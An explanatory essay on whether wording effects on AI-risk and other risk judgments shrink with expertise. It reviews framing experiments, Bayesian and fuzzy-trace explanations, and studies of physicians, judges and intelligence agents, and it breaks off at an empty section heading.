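# Do framing effects on AI risk judgments shrink with technical expertise?

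## What is a framing effect, and what would it mean for expertise to shrink it?

A framing effect is a change in people's average judgment caused by how a question or message presents its subject. Psychologists measure it by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the answers. Framing effects matter to the debate about risks from artificial intelligence (AI) because much of that debate relies on people's stated opinions. Survey designers ask machine learning researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, pollsters ask the public, and campaigners test which messages raise concern. If wording changes these answers, it matters by how much, and whether the change is smaller among people who build AI systems than among everyone else.

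In the standard demonstration of a framing effect, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the certain option 400 people would die, while the other option had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same programmes, and the change in wording lowered the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage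 points.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People count gains and losses from a reference point, and each further life adds a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving x lives is x^0.88, an exponent that the two later estimated from people's choices. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option wins. Count deaths instead and the certain loss of 400 weighs about 195, against about 186 for the gamble, so the gamble hurts less. (The full theory also bends the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.)

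The effect replicates well, though 50 points is on the high side. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, estimates it at about 0.6 standard deviations for the disease problem, which is consistent with a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In an earlier meta-analysis of similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 points.

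In their early work on framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) mentioned that they had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) wrote that such failures are "as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones". Neither remark comes with percentages or an explanation of what makes a respondent sophisticated, so both are better read as hypotheses than as findings.

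### Four ways to change an answer

The disease problem uses an equivalence frame, meaning two wordings that state the same facts. In an AI version, half the sample would read that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the other half would read that it has a 90% chance of not doing so.

An emphasis frame stresses one aspect of an issue over another. Messages about extinction and about job losses may both be true, but they differ in content. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied this contrast in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, whose title states the result. According to the University of Zurich's account of the work, people stayed aware of present threats even after apocalyptic warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern rises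 when the message focuses on nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They want to mobilise the public, and their result is more about what raises concern than what changes an estimate of risk.

A question's format is how a survey records the answer, such as with a slider, a list of ranges, or a blank for a percentage. Forecasting surveys also choose between fixed years ("how likely is this by 2040?") and fixed probabilities ("by what year is this 50% likely?"), and this choice shifts AI researchers' forecasts. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) took the wording on extinction from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, replaced the blank with seven ranges, and told respondents to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The ranges change only the format, but someone who gives a higher number under the added assumption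 is answering a different question.

Their study is mainly about a plain argument, which gives people reasons they may not have considered. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no comparison group, so the rise may partly reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

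Some wordings are hard to classify as either equivalence or emphasis framing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines whether describing AI systems in human terms changes views on matters such as responsibility for harm and loss of human control. "The system decided to delete the files" and "the system deleted the files" report the same event, but only the first hints that the system has a mind. Whether this difference counts as equivalence or emphasis depends on how much a reader infers from "decided".

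The kinds of framing effect need separate treatment because resistance to one may not carry over to another. Flusberg reports two experiments in *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?* in which people in the United States and India completed a risky-choice task like the disease problem and a task that varied the metaphor in a message. People's performance on one task was unrelated to their performance on the other. So if physicians resist framing on the disease problem, that wouldn't show that AI researchers resist it when reading an essay on extinction.

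### When is it a mistake to move?

Only equivalence framing effects are errors by definition. They violate invariance, the principle that people who recognise two descriptions as equivalent when they see them side by side should make the same choice when they see either one alone. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who chose differently in the two versions of the disease problem were puzzled by the contradiction, but still wanted to choose differently after rereading the problem.

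Invariance does not apply to the other kinds of frame. A researcher who reads about job losses and then rates AI as riskier may have remembered something relevant. Respondents can infer from a list of ranges which answers the surveyors think plausible, and a good argument should change people's judgments. Smaller effects among experts would therefore mean different things for different frames. They would suggest better reasoning on an equivalence frame, but on an argument they might mean that experts had already heard it, found the flaw in it, or stopped listening.

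Even in equivalence framing, the two descriptions do not always convey the same information. Kühberger describes work by Sher and McKenzie on what listeners can infer from a speaker's choice of words. Speakers tend to call a glass half full when it was empty before, and "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is more than anyone expected. A listener who picks up the hint is using real information. The disease problem also describes its options unequally. The certain option mentions only the 200 who live or only the 400 who die, while the gamble gives both outcomes. When experimenters complete the certain option ("200 saved and 400 not saved"), the effect disappears. DeKay and Dou (2024) give the same explanation in their title, *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*.

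People also read the numbers differently. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which the usual effect appeared among people who took "200" to mean "at least 200", but not among those who took it to mean exactly 200. If engineers habitually read numbers as exact and other people do not, the engineers would show a smaller effect because the two versions would be truly equivalent for them. They would not necessarily be better at resisting framing. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to differences in wording.

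### How large are emphasis effects?

Most messages about AI risk are emphasis frames or arguments, so the disease problem is a poor guide to how much they change people's views. Studies of political framing are a better guide. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames.

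These studies are about citizens and political issues, so they apply to AI researchers only by analogy. Still, the result on competition suggests another explanation for any finding that framing affects researchers less. Someone who works in machine learning has probably heard the arguments for worrying about both extinction and present harms. If competition alone weakens frames, framing would have little effect on that person in an experiment, or on a layperson who had followed the same debate, regardless of technical training.

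### What a smaller effect means

Within one group, the effect is a simple difference between the two arms of the experiment:

effect = average answer to version B − average answer to version A

Expertise shrinks the effect if this difference is closer to zero among experts than among lay people. The gap between the two differences is called the moderation. In an invented example, 60% of physicians choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 40% when they read about deaths. Their effect is 20 points, compared with 50 for the students in the 1981 study, so the moderation is 30 points. Estimating the moderation takes many more respondents than estimating either effect alone.

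A small difference between the two wordings can mislead, though. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* gives a hypothetical sample in which 90% choose the certain option under the positive wording and 75% under the negative one. The wording affects some choices, but most people who read the negative version still choose the certain option, whereas prospect theory predicts that they will gamble. A group of experts who strongly prefer certainty could show a similar difference, or none at all, because nearly all of them pick the same option whatever the wording. The study therefore counts a choice as frame-consistent only if the person took the certain option under the positive wording or the gamble under the negative one. By that measure, neither self-rated ease with numbers nor any measure of thinking style predicted who followed the frame, in samples of 190 undergraduates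 and 316 online workers. However, the measure also counts someone who always prefers the certain option as following the frame whenever they are randomly assigned the positive wording.

Whichever measure they use, experimenters can randomly assign wordings but not careers. If a change in wording shifts researchers' judgments less than lay people's, the reason may be the researchers' training or any other difference between the two groups.

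### What counts as expertise

The question is difficult partly because "expertise" can mean at least four things. Field knowledge is what someone learns by training in a subject, such as how to build and test a neural network. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities. Seniority is rank and years in the profession. Familiarity, in this debate, means having encountered the arguments about AI risk. These often go together, but a professor of computer vision may never have read an argument about extinction, and a philosophy student may have read dozens without ever training a model.

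This distinction mattered at the Harvard event. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 people affiliated with a university and the 64 who were not, but they found a large difference by familiarity. On average, people who had heard "a little" about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points, those with moderate exposure by 10, and those who had heard "a great deal" by 3, while the ten who rated their familiarity as "expert level" lowered theirs by 4.

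That last figure rests on two people who lowered their answers and eight who did not change theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human data may be easier to align with human values. Pretreatment is at least as good an explanation, because people who had met the argument before would already have made whatever adjustment it deserved. "Expert" here means someone who said they were well read in the debate. Nobody checked whether these ten had any technical training, so the result provides little evidence about machine learning researchers.

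### Percentage points or log-odds?

Suppose an experiment gives the same two messages to researchers and to lay people, with these invented results:

| Group | Version A | Version B | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5% | 10% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Lay people | 30% | 40% | 10 | 0.44 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A change between two small probabilities is larger on this scale than an equal percentage-point change near 50%. The researchers' estimates moved half as far as the lay people's in percentage points but much further in log-odds, so whether expertise shrank the effect depends on the scale.

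There are good reasons to use either percentage points or log-odds. A minister deciding how much to spend on a hazard cares about percentage points, because each one adds equally to the expected loss. Log-odds suit the study of belief, because by Bayes' rule the same evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever they believed before. For example, an argument that doubles the odds of extinction should move someone who starts at 5% to about 9.5%, and someone who starts at 30% to about 46%. Both have responded to the argument in the same way, but the first person has moved less than a third as far in percentage points.

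Neither percentage points nor log-odds quite match how probabilities feel. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a rise from 0% to 5% seems bigger than a rise from 30% to 35%, which favours log-odds, but any move off 0% is infinitely large in log-odds. An analyst then has to drop the zeros or replace them with some small number, and that choice can determine the result. The choice of scale also matters when people answer in ranges. With the midpoints that Kestin and Soares used, a step from "under 5%" to "5–20%" is 10 percentage points, and a step from "20–40%" to "40–60%" is 20. In log-odds, the lower step is about twice the size of the higher one.

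The choice of scale matters much less when both groups have similar starting estimates, as the familiarity groups at Harvard roughly did, but researchers and lay people may well differ. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 extinction question gave a median of 5%, while the median answer at Harvard, before anyone had spoken, fell in the 40–60% range. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, so this gap is probably larger than usual. But if the starting estimates differ at all, an experimenter who picks the scale after seeing the data can report either that expertise shrinks framing effects or that it magnifies them.

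## Why might expertise weaken a framing effect, or strengthen it?

Experts usually hold firmer opinions about their subject than lay people do and have already seen most of the arguments, which should make a framing effect smaller. But experts also understand more of what they read, and one theory holds that experience makes people rely more on the broad meaning of a problem than on its exact numbers. Both could make the effect larger. Researchers developed the explanations below in studies of students and the public, on subjects such as medicine and welfare policy, so they apply to AI researchers only by analogy.

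### Firmer opinions

Someone who already knows a lot about a subject has less to learn from one more message. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Call a person's opinion before reading the message the prior: a best guess, with some uncertainty around it. Call the estimate that the message implies the signal, which has its own uncertainty. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the person's guess moves by

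shift = w × (signal − prior)

where w is the signal's share of the total precision. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, so a vague estimate has little of it.

Suppose a message implies that a risk is 10 percentage points higher than the reader thought, and the reader treats the message as an estimate with a standard deviation of 20 points, or a precision of 1/400. If a layperson's prior has the same standard deviation, w is one half and the layperson's guess rises by 5 points. If an expert's prior has a standard deviation of 10 points, its precision is 1/100, four times that of the message, so w is one fifth and the expert's guess rises by only 2 points.

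If readers trust both versions of a message equally, the formula gives

effect = w × (signal in version B − signal in version A)

The prior guess has cancelled out. Researchers and lay people can therefore start from very different estimates, and only the firmness of those estimates affects the result. (The bell curve fits badly near 0%, where many estimates of extinction risk lie, but the same calculation works in log-odds.)

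The prediction that experts move less assumes that expertise makes their priors firmer. That is plausible for the cost of training next year's models, but less so for human extinction, which has no track record to learn from. A researcher who has watched many forecasts in the field fail might be less certain than a layperson. If that researcher's prior had a standard deviation of 30 points, their estimate would move by about 7 points.

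The example also assumes that both groups find the message equally convincing, but experts can often tell a good argument from a bad one. If our expert judges the argument to be strong and gives it a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, w rises to four fifths and the expert's guess moves by 8 points, more than the layperson's 5 despite the firmer prior.

An experimenter could test this explanation by asking people how sure they are of their views on AI risk before they read anything. If experts resist framing because their priors are firm, lay people who are equally sure should change their judgments just as little. Experts should also resist arguments that are new to them, as long as they find those arguments no more convincing than lay people do.

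### Can a choice of words be evidence?

The formula does not explain the framing effect in the disease problem. "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" state the same facts, so the two signals are equal and the predicted effect is w × 0, or zero, for lay people and experts alike. If people still respond differently to the two wordings, either they are not updating by Bayes' rule or the wording contains evidence after all.

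Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects and Rationality* how a speaker's choice of words can be evidence. As an invented example, suppose half of all treatments are deadlier than usual, and doctors describe 60% of these by their mortality rate but only 30% of the others. Out of 200 treatments, patients would hear about mortality for 60 of the deadlier ones and 30 of the rest. A patient who hears "20% mortality" should therefore put the chance that the treatment is deadlier than usual at 60 in 90, or 67%. A patient who hears "80% survival" should put it at 40 in 110, or 36%.

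Sher and McKenzie prove in general that if speakers are more likely to use a wording when some condition holds, then hearing that wording makes the condition more probable. They call this information leakage. They had proposed in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that two descriptions are equivalent in the sense that matters only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the choice between them.

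Speakers do seem to leak information like this. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die with black and white sides six times and describe the result. When black came up three times, 83% of people described the result by the number of blacks if the die had one black side, but only 36% did so if it had five. Three blacks is more than expected from the first die and fewer than expected from the second. Listeners pick up the hint too. In another experiment, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one. People then asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full than people asked for "a half-full cup".

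If leakage causes a framing effect, people who know what is normal should show less of it. A patient might learn something from the word "mortality", but an oncologist who already knows that 20% mortality is typical for the treatment would not. An experimenter could test this by telling lay people the typical rate, which should close the gap between them and the experts if leakage explains it.

This explanation works best for equivalence frames that describe a single proportion, such as beef that is 75% lean or 25% fat. The evidence is much thinner for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred in the disease problem, then had them describe both programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The word "saved" could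 therefore imply that the speaker recommends that option. However, most people described the gamble by both lives and deaths, which the standard problem does not do. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether leakage is important in such problems.

The formula for the prior does apply to the hints in a survey's answer ranges, so someone with a firm estimate should pay less attention to them.

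### Converting the numbers

Experts might also resist an equivalence frame by recoding it, or translating both wordings into the same form. Someone who reads that 200 of 600 people will be saved can subtract and get 400 deaths. If they do this for both programmes and base their choice on the full description, they will choose the same programme under either wording. Some professionals may recode out of habit. A machine learning engineer who reads that a model is 90% accurate probably also thinks of a 10% error rate.

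Recoding works only for equivalence frames, because each wording contains all the information needed to reconstruct the other. A message about job losses, for example, doesn't contain the information needed to reconstruct one about extinction.

Indirect evidence suggests that recoding would weaken the effect. The effect disappears when experimenters complete the description of the certain option. Reyna (2018) notes in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that it is also weaker when the same person sees both wordings, because some people notice that the two problems are the same and suppress the inconsistent answer. But noticing this isn't always enough, since some of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents still wanted to choose differently after comparing the two versions.

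If experts resist framing because they work out the number the frame leaves out, then asking a random half of the lay people to write down that number before they choose should bring that half closer to the experts. The experts' advantage should also carry over to subjects outside their field, because the subtraction is the same. It would not carry over if it came from a firm prior or from knowing the typical rate.

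### Relying on the gist

Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predicts that experience makes people more susceptible to equivalence frames. It holds that people represent information both verbatim, as exact words and numbers, and as a gist, which is the bottom-line meaning. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* gives an example of a gist: "the vaccine's risks are close to nil and its benefits are high". Most adults prefer to decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

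In the disease problem, the simplest distinction is between some people and none. When the options are described as lives saved, the certain option saves some people, and the gamble saves either some or none. Saving some is better than saving none, so people take the certain option. When the options are described as deaths, some people die under the certain option, and either some or none die under the gamble, so the gamble looks better. The theory predicts the same reversal as prospect theory, but without a curve for how people value each additional life.

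The evidence that this tendency grows comes mainly from children. When experimenters show them the odds and prizes on spinners, young children choose roughly by expected value, which is each outcome multiplied by its probability. The framing effect emerges as they grow up. Reyna argues that the same change happens in adults as they gain experience in a field, and *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* repeats the claim that experts rely on gist more than novices do. Going from children to experts is a big inference, because an experienced physician differs from a medical student in different ways than an adult differs from a child. Psychologists have tried to test Reyna's claim directly, including with intelligence agents.

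It is also unclear which problems an AI researcher's experience would cover. Someone who has trained neural networks for 20 years probably has a good sense of what a falling error rate means, but may have thought about extinction no more than anyone else. If such a researcher relies on gist, a 2% chance of extinction might become "AI could kill everyone", and a 98% chance of survival might become "we'll probably be fine".

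Reyna describes a variation that could separate reliance on gist from recoding. It replaces the usual gamble with a one-third chance of saving 630 people, which saves 210 on average, against 200 for the certain option. The theory allows exact numbers some influence, so fewer people should choose certainty, and how many fewer depends partly on numeracy. A person who relies on gist should hardly react to the extra 30 lives, because the choice is still between saving some people and perhaps saving none. Gist would be a good explanation if experts showed a larger framing effect than lay people and reacted less to the extra lives. Someone who recodes should show a smaller framing effect and react more to the extra lives. An expert who is both experienced and good with numbers has reasons to go either way, so the theory makes no clear prediction for engineers as a group.

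### Knowing what a message leaves out

Experts have a different advantage with emphasis frames. If they can fill in what a message leaves out, they are no longer responding to only one side, and Amsalem and Zoizner's result on competing frames suggests that this should weaken the effect.

If experts resist framing because they already have the other side in mind, giving everyone both sides should remove the difference between experts and lay people. Lay people would respond less than they did to the one-sided message, while experts would respond about as much as before.

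### Having heard it before

Experts may also have heard the message's argument before the experiment, which is called pretreatment. Suppose an argument raises a person's estimate of a risk by 10 points the first time they hear it and does nothing after that. If 80% of researchers and 20% of lay people have already heard it, an experiment will find an effect of 2 points among researchers and 8 points among lay people, even though a first hearing moves both groups by the same amount. The experiment measures only the effect of one more hearing, so an argument that has already persuaded a whole profession will appear to have no effect on it.

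Pretreatment and knowledge of the other side both make experts less responsive to a message, but pretreatment also affects people who read no message. In the example, researchers in a control group have already moved by 8 points on average and lay people by 2. Comparing control groups cannot prove that pretreatment caused the difference, because researchers and lay people may have started with different views. Testing a new argument is more informative. If pretreatment is the whole explanation, the new argument should move researchers as much as lay people, but if researchers have a firm prior, it should move them less.

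Pretreatment mainly concerns arguments and emphasis frames. It can also affect an equivalence frame when people recognise the problem, and many professionals probably recognise the disease problem because it appears in so many courses and popular books.

### Understanding the message

Knowledge can help people resist an argument, but they also need some knowledge for an argument to affect them at all. The political scientist John Zaller described opinion change in two steps. A person has to receive a message, by noticing and understanding it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it uncritically. Those with a middling amount of knowledge may therefore change their minds the most, because they understand the message and have few objections to it.

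Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, found this pattern in an experiment with Danish students, who read a newspaper article about a government plan to cut welfare payments. One version stressed that the plan would encourage people to find jobs and the other that it would create poverty, but both gave the same facts about the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the plan was 0.55 after the article about jobs and 0.36 after the one about poverty.

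Slothuus then divided the students by how many of six questions about politics they answered correctly. The effect was 0.11 among the least knowledgeable (not statistically significant), 0.31 in the middle group and 0.16 among the most knowledgeable. These groups had only 49, 69 and 88 people, so the peak in the middle is suggestive at best, and we can't tell whether the effect differed between the least and most knowledgeable. The questions tested general political knowledge, such as whether Austria belongs to the European Union, rather than expertise on welfare.

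The experiment also suggests how a message can move someone who already knows the arguments. Slothuus distinguishes between changing what people believe and changing how much weight they give to their existing beliefs. A reader might come to think that people on welfare have only themselves to blame, or might decide that incentives to work matter more than they had thought. In the middle group, the articles worked in both ways. Among the most knowledgeable, only the change in weights accounted for the effect. An AI researcher who knows the arguments about extinction and about present harms might similarly learn nothing from a message but still give a different answer depending on which of the two it mentioned.

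Firm values also seemed to weaken the framing effect. The effect was 0.10 (not significant) among students with strong views about economic equality and 0.20 among those with weaker views. This fits the firm-priors explanation, though again the groups were small.

If the least knowledgeable people are less affected by a frame because they don't understand it, a simpler message should affect them more. Slothuus describes experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in which people with little political knowledge understood a frame after seeing it several times. So the effect of a simple warning about job losses may fall steadily with expertise, while the effect of an argument that requires some understanding of how companies train AI models may peak at middling knowledge. Experimenters can check this by testing whether people understood what they read. Zaller's account applies to emphasis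 frames and arguments but not to the disease problem, because everyone can follow both of its wordings.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory could apply to both equivalence and emphasis frames. According to the theory, people work out a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why should I choose this?" and then "why shouldn't I?". The first question tends to bring up more reasons, because recalling one set of reasons makes the others harder to recall. Wording can therefore affect the preference by changing which question comes first.

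*A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* used the theory to study a charge added to a product's price to cover its environmental cost. The charge was called either a "tax", which draws attention to what people pay, or an "offset", which draws attention to what the payment achieves. The paper predicted that more people would choose the costlier product when the charge was called an offset, but that the effect would be weaker among Democrats. This prediction was based on people's politics rather than their knowledge. Similarly, experts and lay people may react differently to a word simply because they feel differently about it.

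*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. Frames changed the order of people's thoughts by 0.34 standard deviations. When experimenters controlled that order, the frame's effect on choices fell from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. The order of thoughts therefore seems to account for a large part of these effects, but not all.

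Query theory's prediction about experts depends on whether they have already settled on an answer. Those who have can recall it without going through the reasons again, so wording should hardly affect them. Experts who have not made up their minds know many reasons on both sides, and the ones that come to mind first may still crowd out the others. An experimenter could test the role of this order by having everyone list their reasons in the same order before answering. If the order of thoughts explains why framing affects experts and lay people differently, that difference should shrink.

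The theory might also help explain why people give different forecasts in the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats. A question about the year in which something becomes 50% likely may first bring to mind ways it could happen, while a question about how likely it is by 2040 may leave more room for reasons it won't.

### What do the explanations predict together?

For an argument or an emphasis frame, a simple formula can combine three of the explanations:

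effect = share who understand it × share who have not heard it × w × distance

Here w is the weight from the Bayesian formula, and the distance is how far the message's estimate lies from what people thought before. Suppose this distance is 20 points for everyone. Among lay people, 30% understand a difficult argument, 90% have not heard it, and w is 0.5. For students with some knowledge of AI, the figures are 80%, 70% and 0.4. For experts they are 100%, 30% and 0.2. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the message:

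| Message | Lay people | Students with some knowledge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult argument | 2.7 points | 4.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Easy argument that everyone understands | 9.0 points | 5.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Difficult new argument, with w at 0.5 for everyone | 3.0 points | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Argument that everyone has already heard | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

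A framing effect is strongest among people with moderate knowledge when the argument is difficult, and it shrinks with knowledge when the argument is easy. It grows with knowledge when the argument is new and training has not given experts firmer opinions. This last case could well apply to AI risk, where new arguments appear often and there are no past extinctions to learn from.

The result also depends on which groups a study compares. With the difficult argument, comparing students with experts would show that knowledge weakens the framing effect, while comparing lay people with students would show that knowledge strengthens it. An experiment with only two groups cannot detect that the effect is strongest at intermediate knowledge.

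## Are physicians, judges and other professionals less affected by wording?

Wording changes the answers of physicians and accountants about as much as those of patients and students, at least on the problems that researchers have given to both groups. Judges may resist framing a little better than lay people, while intelligence agents resisted it less than students did in one small experiment. The questions concerned medicine, money and lawsuits, so the evidence applies to AI researchers only by analogy. It is still useful because several experimenters gave professionals and lay people the same problem, which makes it possible to estimate directly how much expertise changes the framing effect.

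### Physicians

Barbara McNeil and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on physicians in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many patients out of 100 survive. With surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Other people read how many have died by each point, which is 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Each number of deaths is 100 minus the number of survivors, so this is an equivalence frame.

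Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the people who read survival rates chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. Nobody dies during radiation therapy, and people seem to be more impressed by a fall in the risk of dying during treatment from 10% to 0% than by a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students who knew statistics, than among patients.

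*Puzzle*, a teaching exercise about the experiment, gives figures for the physicians alone. Among those who read about survival, 84% preferred surgery, compared with 50% of those who read about deaths. This 34-point effect is larger than the 26-point effect for the three groups together. The exercise simplifies the problem and calls the physicians surgeons, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but they fit Tversky and Kahneman's account.

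Describing deaths pushes people towards the gamble in the disease problem but away from surgery in the lung-cancer problem. Surgery is the riskier treatment because some patients die in the operation or soon after. *Numbers do not add up*, a 2021 paper about this reversal, notes that other medical judgments, such as ratings of drugs, follow the usual pattern. Physicians who are susceptible to framing in one problem are therefore not necessarily susceptible to it in the other.

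Researchers in Geneva made a closer comparison in 2011. They posted a description of an invented drug trial to doctors and to patients who had recently left hospital, and 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients replied. The new drug saved more lives than the old one but caused more side effects. Each person read the result in one of four forms, and the researchers counted how many rated the new drug as more effective:

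| How the trial's result appeared | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival (96% on the new drug, 94% on the old) | 52% | 52% |
| Deaths (4% on the new drug, 6% on the old) | 68% | 67% |
| Relative reduction (deaths fall by a third) | 94% | 89% |
| All three | 70% | 71% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. The first two rows show an equivalence frame, in which switching from survival to deaths changed doctors' answers by 16.5 points and patients' by 15.1. A doctor who habitually converted 96% survival into 4% mortality would have answered both versions alike, so this result counts against the idea that professionals convert the numbers without being asked.

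The relative reduction isn't equivalent to the other forms, because it leaves out how many people die on the old drug. A fall of a third could mean 60% to 40% or 6% to 4%. Given this description, 94% of doctors preferred the new drug, 24 points more than when they had all the figures, although their experience reading trial results should help them notice the omission. For patients the difference was 18 points.

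Other research on doctors is harder to interpret. A 1999 review found only 12 articles that reported randomised trials of framing on doctors, and many had seriously flawed methods. In a later experiment, physicians considered whether to recommend removing a patient's healthy breast as a precaution against cancer. Of those who read about an increase in mortality, 64% recommended it, compared with 46% of those who read about an equal decrease in survival. That is close to the Geneva result, but the experiment had no lay group for comparison.

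The framing effect in physicians can also depend on who the patients are. The dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine* describes a problem in which physicians chose a treatment for one of two groups of patients. They showed the usual framing effect when the patients had haemophilia and none when the patients injected drugs. Their choices resembled those of students in an earlier experiment by other researchers.

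Framing may matter less outside the laboratory. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians as they decided on further treatment. The researchers expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when the physician described the outcomes negatively, but they found no significant association. The study was not an experiment, because physicians chose their own words. Patients could also ask questions and hear the outcome described in several ways. The sample of 100 decisions is too small to rule out an effect of the size seen in Geneva.

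### Judges

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US magistrate judges, who handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts, and published the results in 2001. In the framing problem, a plaintiff was suing for $200,000 in a copyright case and had an even chance of winning. A trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees it could not recover.

Some judges read that the defendant would pay $60,000 to settle and said whether the plaintiff should accept. Others read that the plaintiff would settle for $140,000 and said whether the defendant should pay. About 40% of the judges advising the plaintiff recommended settling, which would be a certain gain, compared with about 25% of those advising the defendant, for whom it would be a certain loss.

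The two cases are equally good opportunities to settle, because settling is worth $10,000 more than a trial to either side. A trial would leave the plaintiff with either $150,000 or a loss of $50,000, an average of $50,000. It would cost the defendant either $250,000 or $50,000, an average of $150,000.

This is a weaker test of invariance than the disease problem, because the plaintiff and defendant are different parties. A judge might reasonably think that a company with many lawsuits can afford to gamble and an individual author can't. Assumptions like this could explain some of the 15-point effect.

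Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich concluded that judges were somewhat less susceptible to framing than lay people. But the lay people were tested in other experiments with different problems, which could explain the difference. Magistrate judges also spend much of their time helping parties to settle, experience that most professionals in framing experiments lacked.

The judges did no better than lay people on two other biases. One was anchoring, in which a number that should be irrelevant pulls an estimate towards it. The judges estimated the damages for a person with severe injuries. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had no merit, but the judges who read it gave an average estimate of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

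The other was hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable to people who know that it happened. The judges read about the same case but were told different outcomes of its appeal. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, they tended to pick the one they had been told.

So the same people may resist one bias slightly and show others in full, which is a reason not to treat susceptibility to bias as a single trait that expertise raises or lowers. Specialising does not seem to help much either. In 2006 Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich reported that anchors and frames affected bankruptcy judges, who hear only one kind of case, though irrelevant details such as a debtor's race did not.

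### Intelligence agents

Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predicts that experienced people rely more on gist and therefore show larger framing effects. To test this, she and her colleagues gave 30 risky-choice problems to intelligence agents, students and college-educated adults in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses. There were 36 agents, 54 adults and 63 students, according to Jarrett's *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (2013). The scenarios concerned human lives, and one was the disease problem.

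The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults were generally about as susceptible as the students, sometimes more so, but less than the agents. Susceptibility seemed to rise with experience, the opposite of what most theories predict.

Reyna and colleagues also changed the problems so that the students looked as biased as the agents. Their method for this kind of test is to leave out part of the gamble's description. If the description mentions only the two-thirds chance of saving nobody, the contrast with saving some people stands out, and the framing effect grows. The students' result suggests that agents make this contrast on their own, but it doesn't show that their work taught them to do so.

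The agents may differ from the students in many other ways. People who join an intelligence service may already feel differently about risking lives. The adults in the comparison group resembled the students, not the agents. About one in six of those counted as agents also worked in administration. Thirty answers per person give a good measure of how wording affected each of the 36 agents, but they don't make the sample more representative of the profession.

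### Accountants

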